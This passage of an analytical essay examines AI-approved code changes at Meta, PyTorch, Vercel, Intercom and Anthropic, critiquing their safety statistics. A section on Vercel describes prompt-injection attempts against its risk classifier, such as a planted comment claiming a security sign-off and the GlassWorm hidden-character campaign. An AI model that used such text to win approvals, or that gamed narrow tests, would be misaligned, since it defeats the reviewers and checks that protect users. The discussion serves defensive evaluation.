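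To use this option, authors must have an eligible job or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and they must belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when something breaks. Interns working as software engineers must have been at Meta for at least 60 days. These rules make it more likely that somebody who understands the change can respond if it fails.

Reviewing code after it ships removes the wait, but it still takes the reviewer's time. Any defect also stays live until someone reads the code, which is acceptable when a revert would undo the damage. If the shop makes a mistake in how it sorts search results, customers see a badly ordered list for an afternoon. But if it changes the cutoff from 300 days to 30 in the job that deletes old stock records, the extra records will be gone before anyone reviews the change the next morning. A team that copies this idea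 should exclude changes whose effects it can't reverse, even if they score as low-risk.

A reviewer who knows that a change has been running for a day without complaints may also be tempted to approve it without checking it carefully. Still, these reviews could show what people find in changes that RADAR classified as safe. Adams and colleagues don't report what the reviewers found.

### The results and what they compare

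By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. Changes that RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Based on statistical tests, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The tests can't show that automated review caused the differences, because RADAR selects changes that look safe. Those changes should cause fewer incidents than the ones it doesn't select, whoever reviews them. If the shop merges spelling corrections automatically and has people review every change to the checkout, the spelling corrections will cause fewer incidents even with no review at all.

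In the 2023 data, the half of changes that the language model rated riskier contained 88.5% of the incidents and the safer half 11.5%, a 7.7-fold difference in incident rate. With the older formula, the difference was 5.5-fold. These changes had all gone through Meta's ordinary process, so sorting them by risk score was enough to produce the gap. RADAR selects a much narrower set of changes. It also excludes sensitive code, favours sources with no recent incidents, and uses an AI reviewer to look for types of change that rarely break anything. Selection could plausibly account for all of the fiftyfold difference.

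RADAR could even have increased incidents. The paper reports that these changes had one fiftieth of the usual incident rate, but if human reviewers would have kept the same changes to one hundredth, RADAR doubled their incidents.

The revert rate fell much less than the incident rate, which also fits this explanation. Meta trained the risk score to predict incidents, so choosing changes by that score should reduce incidents more than reverts.

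Another problem is that Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of them. If the rest never merged, they could hardly have caused an incident, and the rates per merged change would be about one thirty-first for incidents and just over half for reverts. If many of the rest merged after human review, the figures partly describe human-reviewed code.

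The paper also reports only combined rates, without separating the changes by source. RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, a small share of what RADAR handled at its peak. If deterministic codemods made up much of the total, the good results would be stronger evidence about fixed, mechanical edits than about code written by language models.

According to a footnote, domain experts examined every incident among the RADAR changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The footnote is oddly worded, but this is the most natural reading. If the experts were right, removing the reviewer did no harm in those cases. This is better evidence of whether human review would have helped than the comparison of rates. But the experts were judging in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues don't explain how the experts decided or how many incidents there were.

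There were probably few incidents. At the 2023 rate of 0.17%, 535,000 changes would normally lead to about 900, and one fiftieth of that is 18. The true number could differ a good deal because the 2023 rate came from one organisation within Meta.

### Moving the threshold from P25 to P50

After Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automatic approvals without making the code less safe.

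The paper doesn't give the approval rate before the change, so we can't tell how much it rose. It gives incident and revert rates only for the whole study, so a rise in incidents after the switch could be hidden in the total. No group stayed at P25 for comparison, and the paper acknowledges that Meta may have been adding new sources or changing the AI reviewer at the same time.

If P50 admits only the safer half of all changes, RADAR could approve 60.31% of eligible changes only if they were already safer than average or if many of them skipped the threshold. Both are likely, and either would make RADAR's changes harder to compare with the rest.

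The useful figure for a team that wants to move its own threshold is the incident rate among the changes it would newly admit, here those between P25 and P50. These changes are riskier than the ones already getting through, but an average that includes many very safe changes can hide that risk. The team could keep reviewing the P25 to P50 changes for a month and count how often reviewers find something serious.

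### A reduction of "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* takes it to mean that RADAR was 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. The figure could also mean that the median for human-reviewed changes was 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%.

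The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower. If these figures were averages, shorter reviews could explain at most half of the overall saving, because review time can't be longer than the total. That limit doesn't strictly apply to medians, but the gap suggests that much of the saving came from something other than faster review. RADAR's changes may have been easier to finish.

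Adams and colleagues describe their method as similar to difference in differences, which compares the change in one group over time with the change in another. This can work without random assignment if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The paper doesn't include the full model, so readers can't judge whether that was likely.

### The paper's own warnings

Much of this criticism appears in the paper's section on threats to validity. There, Adams and colleagues say that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and that other differences could have influenced the results. They add that incident counts, like revert rates, miss some kinds of harm. They also warn that other companies may have less reliable tests and less gradual releases.

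The abstract and conclusion are worded less carefully. The abstract says that automation can reduce review bottlenecks "without compromising production safety", a stronger claim than an uncontrolled comparison can support. The paper also says that a network analysis found the loss of knowledge-sharing between colleagues to be acceptable so far, but presents no data from it. People learn a codebase partly by reviewing it, and incident counts over a few months wouldn't show the loss of that learning.

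The paper does show that a large company can run such a system on hundreds of thousands of changes without an obvious disaster, but it leaves open how many defects human reviewers would have caught.

### A randomised trial on the riskiest changes

In a five-week experiment at Meta, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two groups. One group went through normal review. In the other, Meta's system assigned an additional expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could dismiss the warning if they gave a reason.

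The additional reviewer made a modest difference. Reviewers left 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and about 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merge rose by less than 0.5%. Because the groups were assigned at random, the additional reviewer almost certainly caused these effects.

It is less certain that the code became safer. The researchers measured comments and risk scores, not incidents, and the score is based on the title and test plan as well as the code. An author could probably lower it by describing the tests more fully, without improving the code or the tests. The trial was also too small to measure incidents well. At the 2023 rates, each group would have had about 70 incidents, too few to distinguish a 10% reduction from chance.

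Meta could run a similar trial by sending a random sample of RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers before merging. The reviewers could record each serious defect they found, and a few thousand changes would give a reasonable estimate of what RADAR misses. Counting incidents instead would require far more changes, because only three or four incidents would be expected per 100,000 changes if the one-fiftieth figure is right.

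### More incidents across the company

Major incidents rose across Meta as a whole, even though RADAR's incident rate was low. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises figures from internal documents that Reuters published in August 2026. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen only 36%. Major technical and security incidents were up 40%, and the time spent dealing with them was up 70%. Meta declined to comment on the data.

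These figures don't connect RADAR to the increase. One internal post blamed unchecked AI agents for large, disruptive actions, which may have had nothing to do with code review. But the figures show a problem with measuring safety per change. If they all covered the same systems, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half, even though engineers had more incidents to deal with. Agents can improve the rate just by producing many harmless changes. A company that uses tiers should also track total incidents and the hours it spends on them.

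### An open-source version for trusted authors

PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta created, now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May in its guidelines for AI coding and said that RADAR's approvals had been good in internal use at Meta. The project was using GreenLight by November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

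GreenLight approves pull requests only from PyTorch's own maintainers. Anyone can submit code to an open-source project, including people who want to get harmful code past an AI reviewer, and the May guidelines explain that RADAR depends on trusting the author. The plan in those guidelines was to limit automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question.

The guidelines also require authors to read every line of AI-written code that they submit in place of their own, and prohibit unreviewed AI code in the main project. If maintainers follow the guidelines, GreenLight removes the second human reader of a change. RADAR may merge changes from Meta's runbooks that no human has read.

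## Vercel and Intercom: AI approval of low-risk changes

Meta trained its risk score on its own past incidents, but few other companies have had enough incidents to do the same. Vercel, which hosts websites and develops the web framework Next.js, has a general-purpose language model judge the risk instead. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe how the company did this in one large repository, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, customer dashboards and internal tools.

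Developers submit more than 400 pull requests a week to this repository. Every one used to need human approval, and the average wait from "ready for review" to merge was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half of the changes without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Even a careful reviewer has nothing to say about a correct change, so Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "theater" is too strong. But it was reasonable to ask whether a colour change on the marketing site should wait a day for approval.

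### How a change gets its label

Vercel's classifier uses Google's Gemini to label a change high-risk or low-risk based on its title, description and edited lines. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high-risk, and a person must approve them. Visual design, tests, documentation, refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) and features that are still switched off count as low-risk.

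The model must first quote lines from the change as evidence, then explain its reasoning, list what changed, and finally give the label. Each part of a language model's answer depends on what it has already written, so putting the label last means the quotes can influence it, rather than only justify a label already chosen.

If the model finds no evidence of risk in the code, it labels the change low-risk. This works when the danger is in an added line, but the model can't quote a missing line as evidence. Suppose an agent adds a page to the online shop that lists recent orders, but leaves out the code that checks who is viewing it. The new lines only fetch and display orders, and none refers to permissions, so the model could easily mistake the change for ordinary interface work.

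Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always labeled high-risk, and changes to certain files need approval from their listed owners, whatever the label.

Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents, and the weekly total is $51. That is roughly 940 assessments a week for some 400 pull requests, so the classifier presumably runs again when an author revises a change.

### Three phases and three stopping rules

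Vercel introduced the system in phases. In the first phase, the classifier labelled every change, but the labels had no effect. The team spent about three weeks revising the prompt until the labels agreed well enough with its own judgement. In the second phase, an agent posted each label and its reasons as a comment, and engineers could click "Incorrect?" to dispute it. Vercel added the confirmed mistakes to the classifier's test set. The agent started approving low-risk changes only in the third phase, and authors could still ask a colleague for a review.

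Before starting, Vercel decided what would end the experiment:

- reverts above 5.1% of changes, three times the usual 1.7%
- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week (a rollback returns the live site to an earlier version)
- engineers turning against the system.

Setting such limits in advance is good practice, since it's easy to explain away bad results after a launch. But the revert limit was loose, because low-risk changes rarely needed reverting. If 58% of all changes skipped review and everything else stayed the same, the overall revert rate would reach 5.1% only when about 6% of the skipped changes were being reverted, around sixteen times the rate for low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel also mentions a 1% safety threshold for the skipped changes, which is much more useful, but doesn't list it among the stopping rules.

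### Text that tries to sway the classifier

The text the classifier reads can contain instructions from whoever wrote it. For example, someone could write a code comment saying that the security team has already rated the change low-risk. This is called prompt injection, and no known defence stops it reliably.

Vercel therefore limits what a successful attack can do. The model can't run code, open files or contact other services. It can return only one of two labels, which lead to an approval or a warning comment. An attacker who fools the model still can't make it delete anything or send out a password. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, a person reviews the change.

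Vercel also removes invisible characters from the classifier's input. GitHub preserves these characters in a change even though a human reader can't see them, and attackers used them to hide instructions in more than 151 repositories in a campaign known as GlassWorm. Changes from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts get a label but never an automatic approval. Every new version of the classifier must resist three test attacks before Vercel deploys it.

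Passing three tests is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can keep rewording the attempt. Phamous and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which attacks got past twelve published defences 71–100% of the time. They rejected the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the model's instructions after the untrusted text, because attackers who adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

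They are less convincing when they say the worst outcome is one low-risk pull request getting an automatic approval. An attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk, and could do it more than once. The file-owner rule would still stop an edit to protected login code, but other dangerous edits could go live. Keeping strangers out is probably the strongest protection, but it doesn't cover a trusted employee whose coding agent copies malicious text from a web page into a change.

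### What happened to the 671 changes

| Low-risk changes | Merged | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Without human review | 671 | 0 |
| With human review | 513 | 2 (0.39%) |

Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. But each change's author chose whether to ask for a review, and those who were unsure had more reason to ask, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier to begin with. Meta's figures have the same selection problem.

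Two reverts are also too few to show much either way. If they had fallen at random among all 1,184 changes, both would have been in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

Vercel could have had its system randomly choose which low-risk changes needed a reviewer. It would have needed about 6,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting whether the revert rate had doubled from 0.39%. Collecting that many would have taken at least seven months, even if every change in the repository were low-risk.

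Reviewers' change requests are more informative than the reverts. Phamous and colleagues report that reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that is the share of reviewed ones, and the unreviewed ones were similar, reviewers would have requested changes on about six of the 671 unreviewed pull requests. If it is the share of all low-risk pull requests, the estimate rises to about 14. Some of those requests would have been minor, but others may have concerned faults that the revert rate leaves out.

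Only one rollback during the experiment involved an incident. The change affected how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, and a human reviewer had approved it. Vercel reasonably counts this in the classifier's favour, but the system's main safeguard, sending risky changes to a person, failed in the one case where it is known to have mattered.

Vercel has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the AI Gateway that carries the classifier's requests and the Vercel Agent that posts the approvals. However, its account is more detailed than most company blog posts and includes some unfavorable figures.

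### How much a clean record can prove

The calculation for Meta's runbooks also applies to Vercel's reverts. If 0.45% of unreviewed changes needed reverting, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 671. Vercel uses a slightly more cautious method and puts the upper limit at 0.6%, or about four reverts per 671 changes. So the true rate could be zero, or it could be higher than the 0.39% for reviewed changes.

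A record of *n* changes with no incidents rules out incident rates above roughly 3/*n*. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes a similar system at the messaging company Customer.io, which merged more than 500 AI-approved changes in three months with no production incidents. That rules out incident rates above about 0.6%. At Meta's 2023 incident rate, 500 average changes would have had a more than 40% chance of causing no incidents. Companies with bad results are also less likely to write about them.

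A team would need about 30,000 merges without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At Vercel's pace of about 230 unreviewed merges a week, this would take two and a half years, and by then the model and the code would have changed.

Whether a team needs that much certainty depends on what a failure costs. For the shop, suppose again that a review costs £30 and catches half of all serious defects. If a defect would cost £500, review isn't worth it even at a defect rate of 0.45%, because it saves only about £1 per change. If a defect would expose customers' addresses and cost £200,000, review saves £450 per change at a rate of 0.45%, but only £10, less than the review costs, at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A record of 671 clean merges isn't enough to distinguish between these two rates. The case for skipping review therefore depends on keeping changes that could cause expensive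 failures out of the low-risk tier.

### The security changes that the classifier misses

The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes high-risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. Vercel tuned it to err on the side of caution, since skipping a needed review can do far more harm than carrying out an unnecessary one.

That still leaves 8% of security changes for the other rules to catch. If a repository gets *N* security changes a week and the file-owner rule covers a share *k* of those that the classifier misses, then

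*N* × 0.08 × (1 − *k*)

of them could merge without review. Vercel doesn't report *N* or *k*. With 20 security changes a week and three quarters of the misses covered, the result would be 0.4 a week, or about 20 a year. Their authors might ask for a review of some of these.

Three quarters may be optimistic, because the classifier and the file-owner rule are likely to miss the same changes. Code in a folder called "login" looks like security code to a model, and teams remember to protect it. The shop's permission check sits on the order page, among code that arranges tables and buttons, so the model has fewer clues and the team may not have listed the file as sensitive.

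A team can measure this directly by running both the classifier and the file rules on past changes that affected security and counting those that pass both. It needs a fair number of examples. Vercel doesn't say how many security changes its 92% is based on, and if there were only 25, the classifier could plausibly be missing a quarter of all security changes.

### Shorter waits

The average time to merge fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9, but most authors saved much less than 18 hours. The median was half an hour for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for those that didn't, while at the 90th percentile the unreviewed changes merged 58 hours sooner. A large part of the improvement therefore came from the minority of changes that used to wait for days.

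(The 58% in the title is a current figure for all pull requests. During the experiment, 57% of *low-risk* changes skipped review, so the share of all changes must have been lower.)

Large high-risk changes, which people still had to review, got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the average reviewer's load dropped from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Tiered oversight is supposed to speed up the review of risky changes and reduce reviewers' load, and a uniform rule can't do both without adding reviewers.

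It's less clear that the reviews got better. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers had more time, but they had also begun receiving the agent's explanation of why each change was risky, and either could have caused the rise. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%, so having less work evidently didn't make the hurried reviewers more careful.

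The busiest period for merging also moved from 2–4 pm to 6–10 pm, and weekend merges increased. Phamous and colleagues rightly present this as freedom from other people's schedules, but fewer colleagues are around in the evening to notice that something has broken.

### Intercom's stricter reviewer

At Vercel, approval depends on how risky a change looks, so a low-risk change with a bug can get through if the tests pass. Intercom, a customer-service software company that has since renamed itself Fin, uses a system that also tries to judge whether the change is correct.

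Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a set of agents that each do one part of a reviewer's job. One checks whether the author has explained the problem properly, and another checks whether the code matches the explanation. Others look for safety risks, logical errors and departures from the company's conventions. The agents can read the rest of the codebase as well as the edited lines. When Intercom tried the system on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line change to text on a page. The engineers assumed this was a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

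The system does not approve large changes, whatever the agents conclude. In the main repository in May 2026, the limit was 150 lines and the safety agent was passing only 36% of pull requests, according to a Fin webinar. Fin's *2×*, written by the company's technology chief in April, reports that, overall, AI approved 19.2% of merged pull requests with no human reviewer. Of these, 86% were 20 lines or shorter.

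North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a similar system at the backup company Rewind and argues that risk has almost nothing to do with length. A twelve-line change that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows can lock the table and take the service down, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may be harmless. North is right that a size limit alone would be a poor test, but Intercom uses its limit in addition to the safety check, which the twelve-line change would still have to pass. The limit means people must review some large but harmless changes. It also encourages authors to split their work, which makes each piece easier to revert but could hide a problem that appears only when the pieces are combined.

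Intercom tests the reviewer on a collection of old pull requests for which engineers have recorded the correct verdicts, and it repeats the test whenever it changes a prompt or a model. When it tried Claude Opus 4.7, two of the agents got worse, including the one that checks safety, so Intercom kept those two on the older model. Most of the other comparisons were inconclusive because verdicts vary from run to run and the collection was still too small to separate a real change from noise. Without such a collection, a company could upgrade to a newer model and not notice that its reviewer had gotten worse.

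In April Intercom was aiming for AI to approve more than half of all pull requests by the end of the month, partly by widening the criteria for approval. Intercom says it wanted to remove a bottleneck rather than reach a number, but a target like this still encourages looser criteria. The newly eligible changes need separate monitoring, as they did when Meta relaxed its threshold.

Changes that the AI reviewer refuses go to a person. During the webinar, an engineer deliberately added a badly written line to one of the company's busiest pieces of code, and the reviewer correctly objected that it could cause errors. He then joked that all he needed was a human to approve it. Vercel's redirect incident happened in much the same way. A team could reduce the risk of people approving such changes by requiring the human approver to answer the AI's specific objection before merging.

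### Who wrote the code and who approved it

Intercom's most striking figures are its revert rates:

| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend | 0.22% | 2.00% |

The low revert rates in this comparison probably apply mostly to code that an agent wrote and a person approved. Intercom describes the AI-written code as "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline", but the table sorts changes only by who wrote them. In April, agents wrote 93.6% of Intercom's pull requests, while AI approved 19.2%. Even if every AI-approved change was also AI-written, people approved at least 79% of the AI-written ones.

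The comparison isn't very good evidence about authorship either. Once agents write nearly everything, the few changes that people still write by hand are likely to be unusual, such as urgent repairs or work that an agent has already failed at. Danjou (2026), in *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, found a smaller gap in a larger dataset of 153,000 merges by 160 teams that use the merging tool Mergify. AI-assisted changes broke the main version of the code 1.9% of the time, and other changes 4.4%. The study measured breakages, not reverts, and it also compared changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them.

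The direct evidence on Intercom's AI approvals comes from a pilot of just over 100 pull requests. None were reverted, but a sample that small rules out only revert rates above about 3%. In the first four weeks of wider use, Intercom merged 497 changes that Claude had written and the AI reviewer had approved, but it doesn't say how many it later reverted.

Intercom adds that downtime from faulty code changes fell 35% over eleven months while deployments doubled. AI approval was in wide use for only the last few weeks of that period, so it can't have been the main cause of the fall.

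### Whether auditors accept it

Companies that sell software to other businesses often have to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how they protect systems and data. Accenture's *SOC 2* explains that a Type II report typically covers six to twelve months, and that virtually every audit includes CC8.1, a criterion on managing changes. A team that lets AI approve code therefore has to satisfy an auditor as well as its own engineers.

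Phamous and colleagues argue that such standards require a well-defined process for managing changes, but don't specifically require a person to review each one. The wording of the standards supports them. According to AuditFront's *SOC 2 CC8.1*, the criterion requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, but it doesn't specify who or what must approve them. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, explicitly allows code reviews to be manual, automated or a combination, according to the text published by WithPCI.

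Vercel also claims that its records have improved. Under mandatory review, 52% of approvals had no explanation, whereas every pull request now has a written risk assessment. These assessments make it easier to see why a change merged, but they can be wrong.

Intercom spoke to its auditors, Schellman, before using the system widely, and reports working with them to confirm that the process meets SOC 2, the US health-data law HIPAA and the information-security standard ISO 27001, among others. It had long prepared for this. According to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, the first version used fixed rules to approve only low-risk edits, such as documentation and tests, and the company agreed with its auditors on how to proceed before it had an AI reviewer.

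tianpan.co (2026) takes the opposite view. On this account, an approval matters to an auditor because a particular person understood the change and can answer for it, and AI breaks that assumption. The article attributes to SOC 2 a requirement for review by "authorized personnel", which isn't in the criterion. But auditors have to interpret a broad criterion, and some may well interpret it this way. Practice was still unsettled in 2026, when RK, in *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, asked other users of a compliance forum whether anyone had passed an audit with no human approvers.

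Separation of duties is harder to satisfy. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. This comes from guidance that accompanies the criteria, and AAFCPAs (2023) describes that guidance as considerations rather than requirements. The guidance was written with people in mind, and it's unclear how it applies when Claude writes a change and other copies of Claude help to review it. Intercom's reviewer also uses OpenAI's Codex, which gives it some independence, and the company holds the engineer who ships a change responsible for the result.

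Rewind has a stricter rule. Its AI can review a change that an agent wrote, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. An auditor can then identify who is accountable, although that person can merge the change without reading the code.

Neither company has published an auditor's findings on its AI approvals. Vercel says it stayed compliant throughout, but doesn't say whether an auditor has examined the new process over a full reporting period. Even a favourable report wouldn't show whether the approvals were good decisions, which is the main safety question. According to ISACA's *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, auditors mostly check the tickets for each change to see whether someone approved it before release and whether duties stayed separate. They don't reread the code to judge the approval.

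## Anthropic's Claude Code team: zero, one or two human approvals

Vercel and Intercom use AI to decide whether a change needs a human approver. The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses AI to decide how many approvers a change needs. Wang (2026) described the process on 15 October in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, co-written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt.

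Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, so the team faces an extreme version of the review problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced its AI reviewer in March 2026, reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. Volume has since grown much faster. Wang reports that Anthropic's main repository took in roughly 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. Reading 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take more than 300 full-time reviewers. Claude Code has a separate repository, but its team is under similar pressure.

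### From the first test to the merge

Most review now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code), and has to show the output. A second agent then reads the edited lines without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote them, so it should be less likely to repeat the first agent's assumptions.

Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026) recommends three kinds of test for this stage:

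- An end-to-end test goes through a whole task as a user would, such as putting an item in a basket, paying and reaching the confirmation page. An agent can write code that passes a test of one function while the feature stays broken, but that is much harder here.
- A property test starts from a rule that must always hold, such as "a refund never exceeds the price paid", and generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. It can find cases that neither the developer nor the agent thought of.
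- A differential test runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results, as the online shop could do with a thousand past orders before changing its delivery dates.

Once the pull request is open, continuous integration tests it on several platforms. Meanwhile, one group of agents looks for bugs and another votes on each finding, and the author sees only the findings that pass the vote. A separate AI review covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

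The last check before merging is a queue that reruns the tests with the change applied to the latest version of the main code. This catches changes that work separately but not together, such as when one developer renames a function while another adds a call to the old name.

AI review can also go on for too long. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and returns the change to the author to rethink.

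### Who has to approve

A risk classifier determines whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The test suite is probably the best check on a renamed variable, but the best check on a new way of charging customers may be someone who knows how the company handles refunds.

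Some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier's result. According to paddo, they include billing code, the auto-updater and the files that control continuous integration, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. A billing error can overcharge customers. Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so a faulty updater could leave them unable to download the fix. An edit to the continuous integration files could switch off the checks the lighter tiers rely on.

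The team turns each past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on these cases. This is a sensible rule, but when there are few cases the score can rise by chance, as Intercom found.

In paddo's account, this scoring applies to the agents that look for bugs, not to the classifier that sets the number of approvers. A team could also score the classifier on past incidents, but the test would have to include plenty of harmless changes. Otherwise, a classifier that required two approvals for everything would get a perfect score.

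The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, and that person can be the author. This is weaker than requiring an independent reviewer. A developer who asks Claude for a feature and looks over the result counts as the one human, but may share Claude's misreading of what users need.

### Claude reviewing Claude

Every non-human reviewer in the process is Claude. paddo objects that votes from copies of one model aren't independent, so five copies can share a blind spot. In paddo's own trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

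Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. If a second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, only 4% of faults get past both. If both always miss the same faults, 20% still get past, however many copies of the reviewer vote.

paddo looked at 51 reviews in which a model from another company had examined a change after Claude. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of them, and a serious one in 29. One of the bugs made the system count a refund twice after a payment timed out.

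These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of using a different model. Some of the bugs were new, because the author had edited the code between the two reviews, and a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 serious cases. Claude also decided which findings were real. Above all, paddo didn't compare the second model with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. Still, adding another model costs little, and the double refund shows that missing even one bug can be serious.

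### Human time as the target

The team tries to minimise the human time that each change takes, on the condition that reverts and incidents don't increase. Human time includes both reviewing code and repairing the damage when bad code gets through:

*T* = *r* + *q* × *f*

Here *r* is the average time people spend reviewing a change, *q* is the share of changes that later need repair, and *f* is the average time a repair takes. Suppose the shop spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, 2% of changes need repair, and a repair takes ten hours. The total is 27 minutes per change. If the shop cuts review to five minutes and the share needing repair doubles to 4%, the total rises to 29 minutes. Wang describes such cases as moving human time rather than saving it.

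To measure human review, the team tracks the number of human approvals and comments on each pull request and how long it waits for a person. It looks at the 95th percentile of approvals as well as the median, so that it notices the few changes that need a great deal of attention. These measures leave out the time an author spends prompting Claude and checking its work before opening the pull request, which is when most review now happens. The team could therefore appear to save time by shifting work from reviewers to authors.

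The formula also leaves out the effect on users. If the shop could repair a fault in one hour instead of ten, the lighter review would take only about seven minutes per change in total, even though twice as many faults reached customers. The limit on incidents is therefore essential. It would work better if it accounted for severity, since otherwise a page that loads slowly for ten minutes and a leak of customers' addresses could each count as one incident.

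### More merges and a lower revert rate

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The team therefore stayed within its limit on reverts.

The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, there would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many reverts as before. The rate would have to fall by half to keep the total constant.

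It is also unclear from the figures whether the review process caused the improvement, because the models changed during the same months, and a better model would write fewer faulty changes under any review process. *Claude Code's Next Era* (Latent.Space, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 among Anthropic's June releases, followed by Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in August. In a talk transcript that Simon Willison published in July, a member of the team called Fable a "totally different step change improvement".

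The mix of changes may also have shifted. If a team merges ten changes and reverts one, its revert rate is 10%. If agents had split each change into two smaller ones, the same fault would have led to one revert in twenty, or 5%, even though the code was no better.

The revert rate also excludes faults that the team fixes with a further change. Agents make these fixes faster to write, so the rate could fall while the number of faults stayed the same. Changes merged in late September also had less time to cause problems by mid-October than those merged in June, although this probably matters little if the team finds most faults within days.

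Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code and, less than six weeks after the post appeared, began selling a version of the approval system. Like Meta and Vercel, the team could isolate the effect of the process by sending a random sample of the cleared changes to human reviewers.

### When a quick rollback justifies a lighter tier

The team releases each merged change in stages. It first places the change behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release, and Anthropic's employees use the changed version before anyone else. The change then goes to users on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on the "stable" one. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag or revert the change. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a 2025 conference talk, Wolff used three episodes from the team's work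 to argue that internal use and rapid "unshipping" are vital.

A fast recovery reduces the loss *L* from a defect, which has two parts:

*L* = *h* × *t* + *I*

A defect does *h* harm per hour while it is live, the team takes *t* hours to notice and undo it, and *I* is the harm that remains afterwards. Flags and rollbacks reduce only *t*.

The shop's size filter has a 20% chance of a serious defect. With a £2,000 loss from broken search, a review that catches half of such defects saves £200 on average. If that loss comes from ten hours at £200 an hour, and the shop can switch off the filter within an hour, the loss falls to £200 and the average saving to £20. The review costs £30, so the filter can move to a lighter tier.

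By contrast, a specialist's review of the one-line change to who can open customers' orders is worth £1,000 on average, with or without a fast rollback. Nearly all of the change's possible £200,000 loss is *I*, because reverting it can't take back addresses that a stranger has already copied.

| Faulty change | While it is live | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Search results in the wrong order | Customers struggle to find products | The order is correct again |
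| Customers charged twice | Money leaves their accounts | The shop must refund each payment |
| Emails sent to the wrong people | Strangers learn what others bought | Nobody can recall the emails |
| Stock records deleted too early | The records disappear overnight | They are still gone, unless there is a backup |

A backup can make a permanent loss temporary, so a team can sometimes move a change to a lighter tier by preparing the recovery instead of adding a reviewer. The team should test the recovery first, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

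Gradual release helps with some permanent harms. If a change charges customers twice and the shop has released it to only 1% of them, the other 99% are safe. But gradual release doesn't help much with the permission change, because any customer in that 1% could read everyone else's orders.

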